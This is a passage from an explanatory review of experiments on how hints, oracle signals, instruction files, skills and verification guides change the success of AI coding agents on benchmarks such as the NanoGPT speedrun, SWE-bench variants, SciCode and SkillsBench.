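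The experiments covered six hint conditions: no hints, each format alone, pseudocode with text, and all three together. Running every combination three times gave 6,840 runs, averaging about 10 hours each.

### Results by hint format

Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20% of the human speedup on average. The table shows the scores with hints, averaged over the five search methods.

| Hints | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
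|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 41% | 13% | 19% | 13% |
| Text | 20% | 7% | 16% | 9% |
| Mini-paper | 16% | 13% | 18% | 18% |
| Pseudocode and text | 33% | 24% | 19% | 16% |
| All three | 36% | 34% | 20% | 23% |

Pseudocode helped o3-mini by more than 20 points, and by about the same amount with every search method. Prose alone helped this model far less. The mini-paper also helped far less, which is surprising because it was supposed to contain the pseudocode.

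The highest score in the experiment was 46%, for o3-mini with multi-AIDE and all three formats. This is weak evidence that three formats are better than one, because the same agent recovered 43% with pseudocode alone, the standard deviation between repeats was 2 to 4 points, and 46% is the best of 100 combinations of model, search method and hints. On average, o3-mini did worse with all three formats than with pseudocode alone.

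o3-mini also did slightly worse than the other models when it had no hints. If agents need a base level of competence to use hints, as Edwards and colleagues concluded, the unaided score is a poor measure of it, because here the model with the largest gain started slightly behind the rest.

The averages for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are misleading in another way, because a minority of good runs must account for most of each average. When Zhao and colleagues left out the best and worst quarters of the results (the interquartile mean), both models' averages were close to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote much faster scripts, but its scripts crashed more often than any other model's. With the mini-paper alone, it recovered 34% in AIDE search and 6% in flat search.

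A script might run faster because of a change unrelated to the hint, so Zhao and colleagues compared the agents' code with the human solutions, using both a numerical measure of similarity and R1 as a judge. Scripts closer to the human solution tended to recover more of the speedup, and with the numerical measure this link was stronger for the richer hint formats. At least part of the gain from hints therefore seems to come from agents implementing them.

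### Why extra guidance lowered some scores

R1 generally did worse with one hint than with none, but it improved greatly with several. In forest search, it recovered 9% with its best single format and 40% with all three. Extra formats usually hurt o3-mini. In flat search, it recovered 40% with pseudocode alone, 27% with pseudocode and text, and 24% with all three.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that R1 produced buggy code because it tried to implement the complex changes described in the hints. Without hints, it often left the script nearly unchanged, which brought no speedup but avoided breaking the code. This explanation is a conjecture, since the paper breaks down crashes by model and search method but not by hint format, so its figures can't show whether hints caused more crashes. It also doesn't explain why R1 implemented the same complex changes much better when given the combined hints.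 Perhaps each format supplied details that the others left out, but nobody has tested that either.

The proposed explanation for o3-mini, that it handles long prompts badly, is also a conjecture, and some results count against it. o3-mini's average rose from 33% to 36% when the mini-paper was added to the pseudocode and text, even though this made the prompt longer. Its best score came from multi-AIDE with all three formats, even though that method's prompts also include a history of earlier attempts. The benchmark has no condition that isolates the effect of length, such as pseudocode padded with irrelevant text to match the length of the combined hints. The content of the prose may have hurt performance instead, through mistakes like the one about the learning rate or by drawing attention to minor changes.

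Zhao and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the models lacked a piece of knowledge. Record 12 cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes by adopting FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for writing fast versions of attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. METR describes the change as essentially a migration to the new tool. The agents did badly on this task, and FlexAttention came out in August 2024, possibly after the training data of R1 and o3-mini ended. Zhao and colleagues therefore added material from a blog post about FlexAttention, including examples of its use, but R1's score fell from 9% to 7% and o3-mini's from 10% to 6%.

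If missing knowledge had been the only obstacle, the scores should have risen. The drops are small, and they come from a single task where both models' scores were already too low to fall much. The test shows that documentation was not enough, but not what else was missing.

The hint may also prescribe an approach that doesn't suit the model, as in the Othello case in RExBench. This is a guess for the speedrun, because Zhao and colleagues don't report reading the failed scripts closely.

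R1's drop with single hints may also be partly due to a difference in the prompts. In runs without hints, the prompt told the model to analyse the task, make a plan, write pseudocode for each step and consider possible difficulties before writing any code. In runs with hints, the prompt asked only for code. The missing instruction to plan cannot explain the whole drop, because the runs with combined hints also lacked it and did well. The difference doesn't affect comparisons between hint formats, but it makes every comparison with the unaided score less certain.

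### Building on its own code

In the main experiment, each task started from the human-written script that had set the most recent record. Zhao and colleagues also tried a more realistic setup, in which the agent applied each new hint to its own script from the previous task. For this, they used o3-mini with multi-AIDE and all three hint formats.

The agent recovered about 60% of the first speedup, only about 20% of the second, and none of the third. On the second task, however, o3-mini had recovered about 60% when it started from the human script with only the text description as a hint.

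A likely reason is that each hint describes the difference between two human scripts. Once the agent's script has diverged from the human one, the hint may refer to code that is no longer there, and the agent has to adapt the hint to its own script. Bugs and inefficiencies from earlier tasks also carry over. The experiment cannot separate these causes. Either way, the scores on single tasks depend on the agent starting from a correct, fast script written by people, which it gets in every hint condition.

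### Agents on the speedrun in 2026

There seem to be no results for 2026 models on the 19 tasks. Such results would be hard to interpret because the solutions have been public since May 2025 at the latest, so newer models may have trained on them. METR (2026) found this kind of contamination when it started agents from record 12. Researchers have instead run newer agents on the contest itself, without hints.

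By April 2026, four official records credited an AI agent together with a human contributor. Companies had built all four agents specifically for research and optimization. *Aster* (2026) describes one of them, which cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations by making the low-level code use memory more efficiently. Another, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a problem people had missed for months. METR rates all four contributions as shallow to moderate, about the same as a random sample of recent human contributions. It is unknown how much the human partners directed the agents or how many attempts failed.

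In July, METR published an experiment with general-purpose models. Six agents started from record 78, a training time of about 86 seconds, and could each spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR then re-ran their scripts many times to remove lucky timings. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared. METR estimated very roughly that a 1% improvement takes 16 hours of human effort, based on interviews with contestants and estimates by a model, so the best agent did the equivalent of about three days' work. The contest's maintainer judged that only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes he would accept. He rejected some of the others as brittle because they were fitted too closely to the exact target.

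Agents have made more progress on the optimizer track, a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, covers 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. The runs started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human result. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and Opus 4.8 closed 39%.

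This is the same calculation as FSR with steps in place of minutes, but 82% is not comparable with the scores below 20% from 2025. Fable 5 worked for almost nine days, and its score comes from the most promising of several runs. It also started well behind the best human result, so easier improvements were still available. The starting point may matter a lot, since Opus 4.8 cut the number of steps by 8% from the tuned baseline but the training time by only 1.5% from record 78. Prime Intellect also cites NanoGPT-Bench, a test in which agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

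Still, implementing a known improvement seems to be less of an obstacle than it was. The models of early 2025 often could not implement a change that a hint described in detail, whereas in Prime Intellect's runs almost every model found the same useful changes to the optimizer by itself. The better models were better at running experiments: they repeated borderline tests, went back to ideas that had failed under earlier settings and removed changes that no longer helped. None of the models found a fundamentally new method. Pseudocode for a known improvement would probably help these models less than it helped o3-mini, though no experiment has tested this.

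It is unclear whether outside information helps the agents. Prime Intellect gave them a tool for searching research papers in a few runs and found them slightly more creative without it. It also suspects that agents in its earlier experiments had few new ideas because they focused too much on other contestants' submissions. But originality and speed are different goals. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes one of those earlier experiments, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both beat a human baseline of 2,990 steps. In August, without internet access, GPT-5.5's best result was 3,234 steps. The earlier experiment lasted two weeks and GPT-5.5's best run in August about a day, so the loss of outside information may explain only part of the difference.

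## Which missing information holds software agents back

The hints in RExBench and the speedrun benchmark mixed several kinds of information. A few lines of pseudocode can reveal where to edit, which function to call and what the result should look like, so a rise in the success rate doesn't show which of these the agent lacked. Supplying one kind at a time can isolate its effect.

### The oracle method

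The experimenter writes a program that extracts one kind of fact from a task's known gold solution, such as the list of lines the solution changes. This oracle signal goes into the agent's prompt, and the agent must find everything else itself. The hint gain measures how much that kind of information helped. Because a program extracts the signal, every task gets the same kind of help, which is hard to ensure when people write hints one by one.

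Experimenters usually treat the result as an upper bound. If telling an agent exactly which lines to edit raises its success rate from 25% to 35%, a better search tool should add at most 10 percentage points, since no tool can do better than finding the right lines every time.

This reading assumes that an agent that finds a fact gains only that fact. But an engineer who traces a bug to its source also learns about the surrounding code, and an agent that did the same might exceed the supposed upper bound. The gain also depends on what else the agent knows, so a signal that helps little alone can help a lot when combined with another.

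### Five signals from the known solution

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-SWE*, applied this method to bug fixes and other changes in real software projects. They extracted five signals:

- A reproduction test fails on the old code and passes once the change is correct. In one task from Django, the tests create a database constraint with the argument `violation_error_code="custom_code"` and check that the constraint stores it. The agent receives the tests' code and the command that runs them.
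- A regression test already passes and must keep passing. For another Django task, the signal is the command that runs the date-parsing tests and a list of their names.
- The edit location is the code that the gold solution changes. For Vuls, a security scanner, it includes lines 134–142 of `detector/detector.go` and lines 110–116 of `detector/wordpress.go`.
- The execution context is the chain of function calls that leads to the problem, with about 15 lines of code around each call. In an example from attrs, a Python library for defining classes, the chain runs from `define` through `wrap` and `do_it` into a second file.
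- API usage lists the function calls that the gold solution adds or modifies. For Sphinx, a documentation generator, one entry says that `unparse(elem)` belongs near line 111 of `sphinx/domains/python.py` and includes the function's definition.

Li and colleagues used SWE-agent, a scaffold with only a command line and a simple file editor, and let each run take up to 120 steps. They chose it because a more elaborate scaffold might already be better at finding some signals than others. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified (459 tasks), the newer SWE-bench Live (353), and the Python and Go parts of SWE-bench Pro (220 and 211). About two thirds were bug fixes, a quarter were new features, and the rest were refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results describe agents of 2024 and 2025.

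### Success rates with one signal

All five signals raised the average success rate for every type of task, but reproduction tests raised it far more than the others.

| Signal supplied | Bug fixes | New features | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 13.3% | 28.4% |
| Regression tests | 29.2% | 15.6% | 29.9% |
| Edit locations | 37.1% | 21.6% | 39.0% |
| API usage | 37.7% | 21.2% | 50.0% |
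| Execution context | 39.8% | 22.6% | 40.9% |
| Reproduction tests | 67.3% | 59.5% | 70.4% |

These averages can't cover all the runs. With execution context, the seven combinations of model and benchmark that Li and colleagues report average about 51%, which is higher than the average for any of the three task types above. The table probably leaves out GPT-5's runs on SWE-bench Verified, where it solved 85% of tasks with execution context.

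The ranking is clear at the top and bottom but not in the middle. Edit locations, API usage and execution context are within three points of one another for bug fixes and new features, although Li and colleagues describe the ranking as consistent across task types. The gap is wider only for refactoring, where API usage is about 9 points ahead, but that result is based on only about 120 tasks.

The order also varies by benchmark. Edit locations came second on SWE-bench Verified but fell behind execution context and API usage on SWE-bench Live and SWE-bench Pro. To see why API usage helped less on SWE-bench Verified, Li and colleagues examined 50 of its tasks and found that most of the calls were to basic built-in functions. Many of the others were to popular libraries such as Django, which the models probably knew already. Across the benchmarks, about 82% of the non-built-in functions belonged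 to the project itself. An agent that lacks API usage information therefore usually needs to search the project more thoroughly, and outside documentation would help less often.

### Why reproduction tests help most

A bug report is often ambiguous, but a test specifies exactly what the program must do, including in unusual cases the report may not mention. The agent can also run the test after each edit and read any error.

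The first of these benefits may matter more than the second, unlimited checking. Agents with reproduction tests averaged 4.7 test commands per task, compared with 11.5 for agents without any signal, and they also read fewer files and made fewer edits. They would probably have run more tests if unlimited checking were the main benefit.

The benchmark grades the agent with these same tests, so an agent that sees them could write code that passes without solving the problem. Li and colleagues inspected 50 of the agents' solutions by hand, had GPT-5 judge the rest, and found no such cases. The tests may still supply part of the specification, such as the argument name `violation_error_code` in the Django example if the issue doesn't give it. New features leave the most details of this kind open, and the tests raised the success rate for new features more than fourfold.

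Missing specification is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though. OpenAI's audits put the share of broken tasks at 16% or more for SWE-bench Verified and 27% to 34% for SWE-bench Pro. At those rates, turning every broken task from a certain failure into a certain success would add fewer points than the 42 to 46 that the tests added. The comparison is rough, because the SWE-bench Verified figure is a minimum and the audits didn't cover SWE-bench Live.

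Agents also failed many tasks when they had every test that would decide their grade. Given both the reproduction tests and the regression tests, GPT-4o solved only 58.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5 solved 56.8% of the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

### Tests written by a stronger agent

In a further experiment that avoids the leak, Li and colleagues had a stronger model look for each signal without access to the gold solution, then passed its findings to a weaker model, which tried to solve the task. For the reproduction test, the stronger model had to write a test from the issue and confirm that it failed on the current code. The stronger model had 50 steps and the weaker model had 70, so the total matched the 120 steps of a single agent.

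The weaker model attempted 100 random tasks from each benchmark three times, both with the signals and alone. GPT-5 helped GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped GPT-5 on the other benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points each signal added to the weaker model's success rate.

| Signal found by the stronger model | Verified | Live | Pro (Python) | Pro (Go) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
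| Regression tests | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Edit locations | 12 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| API usage | 8 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Execution context | 14 | 14 | 9 | 10 |
| Reproduction tests | 26 | 24 | 28 | 19 |

Neither model saw the hidden tests, so those tests cannot explain these gains. The gains are the study's best evidence that a good reproduction test helps with the work itself. The combination did better than the stronger model alone. In every benchmark and run, the reproduction tests let the weaker model solve more than four tasks that neither model had solved by itself.

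But the stronger model passes on more than a signal. Writing a test that covers the unusual cases requires working out what the issue requires, so the weaker model also receives the result of that reasoning. Li and colleagues checked whether the division into two stages itself caused the improvement by using the weaker model for both stages on SWE-bench Live, and the success rate rose by at most 4 points. Telling an agent to write a test first therefore seems to be of little use if the agent can't write a good one.

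Reproduction tests were also fairly cheap to produce. On SWE-bench Verified, producing them with GPT-5 cost an average of $0.39 per task, compared with $0.66 to $0.89 for each of the other signals. On the harder benchmarks, only edit locations cost less.

Agents can already write many of these tests. *Echo* (Fei, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes one test per issue and succeeds on 66.28% of SWT-Bench Verified, a benchmark for reproducing reported bugs. That was the best result for an open-source system in March 2026. A test can succeed on this benchmark without being as thorough as the developers' own, so it may help less than the oracle version.

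### Combining signals

Li and colleagues gave agents all five signals in four combinations of model and benchmark, and the agents solved at least 97% of the tasks in each. One combination used GPT-4o, which solved fewer than half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks when given only the execution context.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that their list of signals is complete. It probably is, but together the signals also reveal much of the gold solution. The agent knows where to make every edit, which function calls to write there with their exact arguments, and which tests the result must pass. A result near 100% shows that these models can assemble a solution from nearly complete instructions. It also shows that almost all the tasks are solvable once an agent has the tests, though many are unfair without them.

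Tests with two signals are more informative because they show what one signal adds when the agent already has the other. In the next table, the agent starts with the execution context.

| Signals supplied | GPT-4o, SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5, SWE-bench Pro (Python) |
|---|---|---|
| Execution context only | 39.4% | 31.7% |
| With regression tests | 39.8% | 31.8% |
| With edit locations | 44.0% | 34.1% |
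| With API usage | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| With reproduction tests | 64.9% | 79.1% |

Regression tests added almost nothing, which makes sense because they only show an agent that it has broken something. Information about API usage helped GPT-5 on SWE-bench Pro three times as much as it helped GPT-4o on the older benchmark, probably because SWE-bench Pro's tasks depend more on functions that a model hasn't seen before.

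### Why edit locations rank low

An expert would usually offer a localization hint first, and in RExBench these hints raised the success rate of most OpenHands agents by 8 to 20 points. Their low rank on the harder software benchmarks therefore needs an explanation.

Edit locations rank low partly because of how Li and colleagues built the signals. A chain of function calls is easy to record when the old code crashes, but this happened in only 281 of the 1,243 tasks. For the other 962, they recorded which calls led to the lines that the gold solution changes, so the execution context for these tasks includes a route to the edit location. API usage also gives the file and approximate line for each call. Both signals rank above edit locations, and both contain much of the same information and more. The small gain from adding edit locations to execution context therefore doesn't show that location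 is unimportant.

The instructions may have lowered the score too. They required agents that received edit locations to edit all of them and nothing else. Some bugs have more than one valid fix, so an agent that planned to change a different file had to abandon its plan. Claude 3.7 Sonnet similarly dropped working code in favor of a prescribed function in the Othello task.

The agents' behaviour indicates that they could often find the right place by themselves. When given the locations, they read an average of 4.0 files instead of 8.0, but they still had to work out what to change and made slightly more edits, 9.3 instead of 8.8.

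A small extension of the model used for RExBench shows how a location hint can look unimportant when the agent also lacks other information. Suppose a run succeeds only if the agent finds the right places (probability *f*), understands exactly what the change must do (*u*) and writes it correctly (*m*). The unaided success rate is *fum*, which is 22% if *f* = 0.7, *u* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.8. Perfect locations alone raise *f* to 1 and the success rate to 32%, a gain of 10 points. A perfect test alone raises *u* to 1 and the success rate to 56%. Giving the agent the locations as well then raises the rate to 80%, a gain of 24 points from the same hint.

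These probabilities are invented, but GPT-5's results on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro fit the pattern. It solved 56.8% of them when given reproduction and regression tests, and 80.0% when given reproduction tests and edit locations. Since regression tests add so little, the first figure is probably close to what GPT-5 would solve with reproduction tests alone, and the locations would then have added about 23 points. For GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, the corresponding figures were 58.9% and 64.9%, a difference of only 6 points.

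RExBench's instructions described the experiment in great detail, so its agents were in a similar position to an agent that already has the test. A localization hint should help more in that situation than with a vague bug report.

An agent may also need to see much more code than it has to edit. The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* reports an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which the repair rate jumped only when more than half of the necessary places in the code were visible. Irrelevant code did little harm once those places were included. An expert who names one file might therefore help less than one who points to several related functions, even if some of them are irrelevant.

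### Expert knowledge in scientific programming

In ordinary software projects, most of the information an agent lacks is somewhere in the code. Scientific programs also depend on formulas and conventions that the code may not contain. Two benchmarks from 2024 measured the effect of having scientists supply this knowledge.

*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 102 data-analysis tasks from 44 published papers in fields such as bioinformatics and psychology. Nine experts reviewed the tasks and wrote up to three pieces of knowledge for each, such as the meaning of a term, a formula or an example of tool use. For a task on predicting drug toxicity, they explained the dataset and named a standard way to represent molecules as numbers.

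Given three attempts at each task, the best agent solved 32.4% of the tasks without this knowledge and 34.3% with it, a difference of two tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents couldn't use the knowledge effectively. Scores for 2026 models don't seem to have been published, so it is unknown whether newer agents would benefit more.

Background information made a larger difference in *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024). Scientists turned their own research scripts into 80 problems, each divided into smaller programming steps, and for many steps they also explained the theory and equations involved. A model solves a problem only if it gets every step right. On the 65 test problems, the best result was 4.6% (three problems) without the background and 12.3% (eight problems) with it. GPT-4o's score on individual steps rose from 25.0% to 35.4%.

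Flaws in the benchmark partly explain those low scores. For *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had specialists check every test problem and found 192 defects that could make a correct solution fail, in 58 of the 64 problems they kept. Many were choices, such as a sign convention, that the hidden answer required but the problem never stated. After corrections, and with the background supplied, twelve current models solved 69% to 92% of the problems, compared with 9% to 27% before.

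Current models still do better with the background. Without it, GPT-5.5's success rate on the corrected problems falls from 91% to 66%, Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 88% to 52%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 78% to 58%. These differences of 20 to 36 points are larger than the best model's gain of about 8 points in 2024. They don't show that newer models depend more on experts, because defects in the original benchmark lowered every score, with or without the background. Most of the new figures also come from single runs, in which one problem changes the score by 1.6 points.

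Hu and colleagues then examined 31 steps that at least two of these three models failed without the background and passed with it. Some failures came from missing facts, as in a problem about light scattering from layers of electrons, where the models used a momentum transfer of *k* instead of the correct 2*k*. Others came from long derivations. For an array of nanoparticles held in place by light, Claude Opus 4.8 left out the stiffness of the optical trap, Gemini 3.5 Flash doubled it, and GPT-5.5 left out a shift in the particles' frequencies, so the three arrived at incompatible equations.

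In other cases, the models already had the information they needed. One problem stated an unusual version of a standard numerical method, and all three models replaced it with the textbook version. The background helped by repeating the equations at the step where the models had to implement them. In another problem, the models chose the right method but made small mistakes, such as halving a time step twice. Added information can therefore help as a reminder or a way to check the work, so a gain from even a carefully isolated signal doesn't prove that the agent was missing the fact it contains.

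## Guidance written once for many tasks

Each hint in RExBench and the speedrun was written for one task. If an agent will do many tasks in the same project or field, an expert can write general guidance once and have the agent use it every time. The expert won't know in advance which bugs the agent will face, so they can't name the faulty function, but they can explain how to run the tests, which library to prefer or how to check a certain kind of proof.

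Guidance written once for many tasks is appealing because it requires little human work per task. If it takes *W* hours to write and maintain and serves *N* tasks, that is *W*/*N* hours per task. Two hours spread over 1,000 tasks is about seven seconds each. The agent's own work per task doesn't shrink in this way, because the agent has to read and follow the guidance in every run.

Standing guidance can contain both hints and specification. A test command that also appears in a configuration file is a hint under the derivability test. A rule that new code must use a library the project has never used is specification, since nobody could infer it from the code.

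### How the guidance reaches the agent

A repository instruction file is a text file in a project's main folder, usually named AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's agent Claude Code. The scaffold normally adds the full text to the prompt, whether or not the task needs it. Developers can write the file themselves or have the agent draft it with a single command. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public projects with such files.

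A skill is a folder containing an instruction file and, optionally, scripts, templates and reference material. At first the agent sees only the skill's name and a one-line description, and it opens the rest if the skill seems relevant. This keeps the prompt short, but the agent may overlook a skill it needs. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million entries in public collections of skills.

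A verification guide explains how to prove that a program is correct. It is delivered in the same way as the other two but covers a different subject. The one tested on the KleverBench benchmark consists of eight skills with reference documents.

### Tests of instruction files

Gloaguen and colleagues compared instruction files written by developers, instruction files written by models, and no file. They built CTXBench, a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects that already had an instruction file. They also tested model-written files on 300 tasks from SWE-bench. Four agents, using 2025 models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted each task once per condition.

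| Comparison | Tasks | Success rate | Cost | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written file against none | SWE-bench | −0.5 points | +20% | 0.87 |
| Model-written file against none | CTXBench | −2 points | +23% | 0.37 |
| Developers' file against none | CTXBench | +2.4 points | +19% | 0.21 |
| Developers' file against model-written | CTXBench | +4.4 points | – | 0.038 |

Neither kind of file changed the success rate significantly compared with no file, but both raised costs by about a fifth. (The paper gives 19% as the largest increase from developers' files, but 19% is the average, and its cost table shows 42% for GPT-5.2.) The developers' files did better than the model-written ones, but the evidence is weak because it doesn't meet the threshold of *p* < 0.0125 that a strict correction for four comparisons would require.

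The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost. But the project overviews that most files contained did not help them reach the relevant code in fewer steps, perhaps because, as in the oracle experiments, agents could often find the right place by themselves.

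The files may also have had little to add because the task descriptions were already detailed. For every CTXBench task, a model that could see the developers' solution wrote the description and included a specification section. An instruction file might matter more with the vague reports that developers often write.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested newer models on 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53% of its runs without guidance and 56% with the project's file always in the prompt. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 59% without guidance and 57% with the file. Letting agents look up topics in a set of guidance files didn't help either. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, since it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

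Khatri examined failed runs that almost passed, with only one to four failing tests, and found none in which a fact from an instruction file would have been enough to fix the result. In one task, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. The agent lacked good design judgment, which a general description of the project doesn't supply.

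Instruction files work much better when they state a preference that the code contradicts. In *Precedent or Intent?*, a 2026 study of how agents extend existing code, all the relevant code followed one pattern, but the experimenters wanted another. Without guidance, no agent adopted the desired pattern in 60 runs. With a written rule, agents adopted it in all 60 runs, whether the rule was in an instruction file or the task description. In a related experiment, a code example without a rule succeeded in only 38 of 60 runs. The rules were specification, since they stated a requirement that the code contradicted. They hardly affected hidden test results, and agents passed those tests in 238 of 240 runs in the related experiment, so a benchmark that counts only passed tests would not have shown the benefit.

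### Tests of skills

SkillsBench found a much larger benefit. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, including science, finance and software engineering, and each task comes with a set of curated skills. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, the skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering.

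In one task, agents had to identify flood risks from records of river flow. Agents without skills improvised statistical methods and succeeded in 1.9% of runs. With a skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard method and the functions for applying it, the success rate rose to 68.5%.

The average gain overstates how much a typical skill would help, because Li, Liu and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter by quality. They also found that the most helpful skills often gave details that the automatic check tests, such as an exact file format. Part of the gain may therefore come from stating requirements that the task instructions left out.

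In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 98 public skills for software engineering without selecting tasks in this way. A model wrote ten tasks for each skill, based on the skill's content, and four combinations of model and scaffold attempted them with and without the skill. The average share of checks passed was 76.6% without the skills and only 76.9% with them. The agents loaded the full skill at the start of every assisted run, so they can't have overlooked it.

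Six skills had statistically significant effects, four helpful and two harmful. With 98 tests at the 5% level, chance alone could produce about five such results, so some of the six may not be real. The largest gain, 17.7 points, is more credible because Han and colleagues could see its cause. The skill led agents to use a configuration library that the tasks expected, while half of the runs without the skill never added that library.

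The difference between the two benchmarks probably reflects how well the skills matched what the agents lacked. Finding a good match is also a problem in practice. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) describes tests on 84 SkillsBench tasks in which agents had to choose which skills to load. Performance fell substantially as the experimenters stopped telling agents to load the curated skills and then added irrelevant ones.

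### The KleverBench kit

Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, tested a guide for a specialized task. In KleverBench, an agent receives a short program and a formal definition of its programming language, and must write a precise claim about what the program computes. A proof tool checks the claim. Other checks reject claims that avoid difficult inputs, for example by covering only cases where a loop never runs.

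The benchmark presents 31 programs in three versions of a small language. The ordinary version uses familiar symbols. The renamed version replaces them with unfamiliar ones, and the swapped version keeps the familiar symbols but exchanges their meanings, so a minus sign means addition. GPT-5.6 Luna attempted each program four times in each version, with and without the kit.

| Language version | Accepted without kit | Accepted with kit | Gain |
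|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 107 of 124 | 111 of 124 | 3.2 points |
| Renamed | 90 of 124 | 109 of 124 | 15.3 points |
| Swapped | 73 of 124 | 92 of 124 | 15.3 points |
| All | 270 of 372 (72.6%) | 312 of 372 (83.9%) | 11.3 points |

The kit helped most where the language's rules had changed, though the ordinary version also left less room for improvement.

The kit came from an earlier project in which the team had agents prove solutions to HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python tasks. Experts examined failed proofs, diagnosed the causes and wrote procedures, specifying when each one applies. Under one procedure, an agent whose proof gets stuck at a loop compares the program's state at that point with its own description of the loop before changing the mathematics.

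According to Zhai and colleagues, the kit consists mainly of procedures for the recurring failures. The entry they trace in most detail began with a specific failure that led to a new instruction. It dates from September 2026, after these runs, and no benchmark has tested it. They say experts helped curate the procedures, but a model may have drafted some of the text. It is also unknown whether the kit's editors had already seen the 31 test programs.

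The gain of 42 accepted attempts doesn't show that the procedures themselves helped, because the prompt without the kit omitted some of the acceptance rules. Agents without the kit also broke a rule against adding extra definitions in 28 attempts, although their prompt probably stated it. Agents with the kit never broke that rule, so the kit may have helped partly by drawing attention to the rules.

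To test this, Zhai and colleagues gave every agent the complete rules, plus either generic advice or an equally long excerpt from the kit. Each agent attempted the 31 programs once, in the swapped version of the language.

| Model | Rules only | Rules and generic advice | Rules and kit excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15 of 31 | 15 of 31 | 19 of 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 17 of 31 | 18 of 31 | 16 of 31 |

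None of these differences is statistically significant. For Luna, the 95% interval for the excerpt's effect compared with the rules alone runs from −10 to +36 points, so it includes both no effect and the earlier gain of 15 points. The excerpt was also only about a twelfth of the kit, and the full kit might help more. The controlled results therefore neither confirm nor refute the original finding.

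### Whether human authorship matters

SkillsBench also tested skills that agents wrote for themselves. One agent read the task and wrote skills without solving it, and a fresh agent then attempted the task with those skills.

| Agent | No skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
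| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Some self-generated skills contained errors presented as fact. In a task about a 3D scan, the skill wrongly gave the units as millimetres, and the second agent calculated a mass that was off by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption.

Such mistakes can't explain the whole drop. In 10 of 12 runs that Li, Liu and colleagues examined with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened or mentioned the skills. Skills that an agent ignores shouldn't affect its success rate, yet the rate fell by 11 points. Missing runs might account for one to three points if they counted as failures, but the rest of the drop for these two agents has no clear explanation. The drop was only 1.3 points in an earlier edition of the benchmark, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills. The editions aren't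 directly comparable, because the current 87 tasks include only 79 of the 86 in an earlier snapshot, and some of those 79 were altered (*Evolve Where It Matters*, 2026).

The large advantage of curated skills is better established, but it can't be attributed to human authorship alone. The benchmark's rules require people to write the task instructions but not the skills, so models may have written parts of the curated skills. People who contributed skills could also draw on professional experience and published material, while the agents had only their training and what they could find in the task's environment. If an agent writes guidance from the same files that the next agent will read, the guidance can save some searching but can't add facts from outside those files.

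Access to such facts probably matters more than who writes the guidance. Developers know which conventions they want, and the KleverBench experts knew where earlier proofs had failed. A model with records of those failures might write equally useful guidance, but none of these experiments compared guidance from people and models given the same information. When Gloaguen and colleagues gave two weaker models instruction files written by stronger ones, success rose by 2 points on SWE-bench but fell by 3 on CTXBench, so a more capable author is not enough by itself.

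### When guidance adds only cost

Guidance adds to the cost of a run without improving the agent's success when it repeats what the agent can easily find, or when the agent fails for a reason that general advice doesn't address. Longer guidance may also help less. In SkillsBench, tasks with short or medium-length skills gained 19 to 21.5 points, while the five tasks with the longest skills gained 0.7. The groups contained different tasks, so length may not be the cause.

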